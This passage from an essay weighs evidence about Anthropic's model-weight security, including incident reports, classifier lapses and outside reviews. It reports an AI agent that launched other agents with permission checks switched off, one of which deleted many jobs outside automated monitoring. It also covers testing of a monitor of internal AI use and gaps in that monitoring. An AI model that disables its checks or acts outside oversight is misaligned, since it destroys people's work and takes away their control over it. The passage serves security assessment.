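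Incidents show what attackers have managed to do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one from April 2026, in which contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody accessed the model weights.

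The contractors were far from being a cybercrime syndicate, yet they were able to use one of Anthropic's most closely guarded models. But using a model through a key is very different from copying its weights, and RAND's levels concern only copying. The incident is better evidence about Anthropic's suppliers, and about how long an intrusion can go unnoticed, than about the defences around the weights.

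In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Automated monitoring of AI use did not cover any of these agents, so Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but the monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes continuous monitoring. Anthropic also has separate security logs, so the case doesn't prove that the weights were unmonitored, but it is a reason to ask how much of the company each control covers.

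OpenAI, which received the same rating in December, has had its security tested more directly. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported in September that participants in a bug-hunting programme had used Claude to break into ChatGPT. A successful break-in shows that one route was open, but it doesn't establish a security level unless the attackers' resources are known and the route leads to the weights.

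### What different assessors can establish

Anthropic knows the most about its own security and has the most reason to make it look good, so its admissions are more credible than its assurances. There is little reason to doubt its statement that it could not reliably stop an attack by a state, but a claim such as "highly protected" needs support from someone else. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had disclosed in August, some of it alarming, on the presumption that it had not silently left out the worst.

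Even if Anthropic reports honestly on its security, it can disclose only the failures it has noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, it ran all the traffic from its human feedback contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic didn't yet know about it when it published its February 2026 Risk Report. These classifiers don't protect the model weights, but a control that does could lapse in the same way.

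As an internal check on its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review took 24 minutes, and the model's response began with a note about its own conflict of interest. The check might catch a known problem that the draft left out, but it can't find a weakness that nobody has written down. Readers who distrust Anthropic also have little reason to trust a review by its model.

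Outside reviewers can do better if they have access to unpublished material. The reviewers for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public February report, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, so readers can see what changed. The review covered automated research, not the security of the weights, but the method isn't specific to that subject. Reviewers with the same access to the security appendix could at least say whether the six hidden caveats are serious.

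They would still be reading documents rather than testing defences. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Similar tests of the defences around the weights would be the most direct evidence of Anthropic's RAND level, provided the testers had roughly the resources of an OC3 attacker and some of them started with an engineer's access.

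A test in which every attempted theft failed would also need careful interpretation. If testers made ten independent attempts to steal the weights, a system that stops only 80 percent of such attempts would still have about an 11 percent chance of stopping all ten. But one successful theft would reveal a specific hole that Anthropic could fix, and the testers could then check whether the fix worked.
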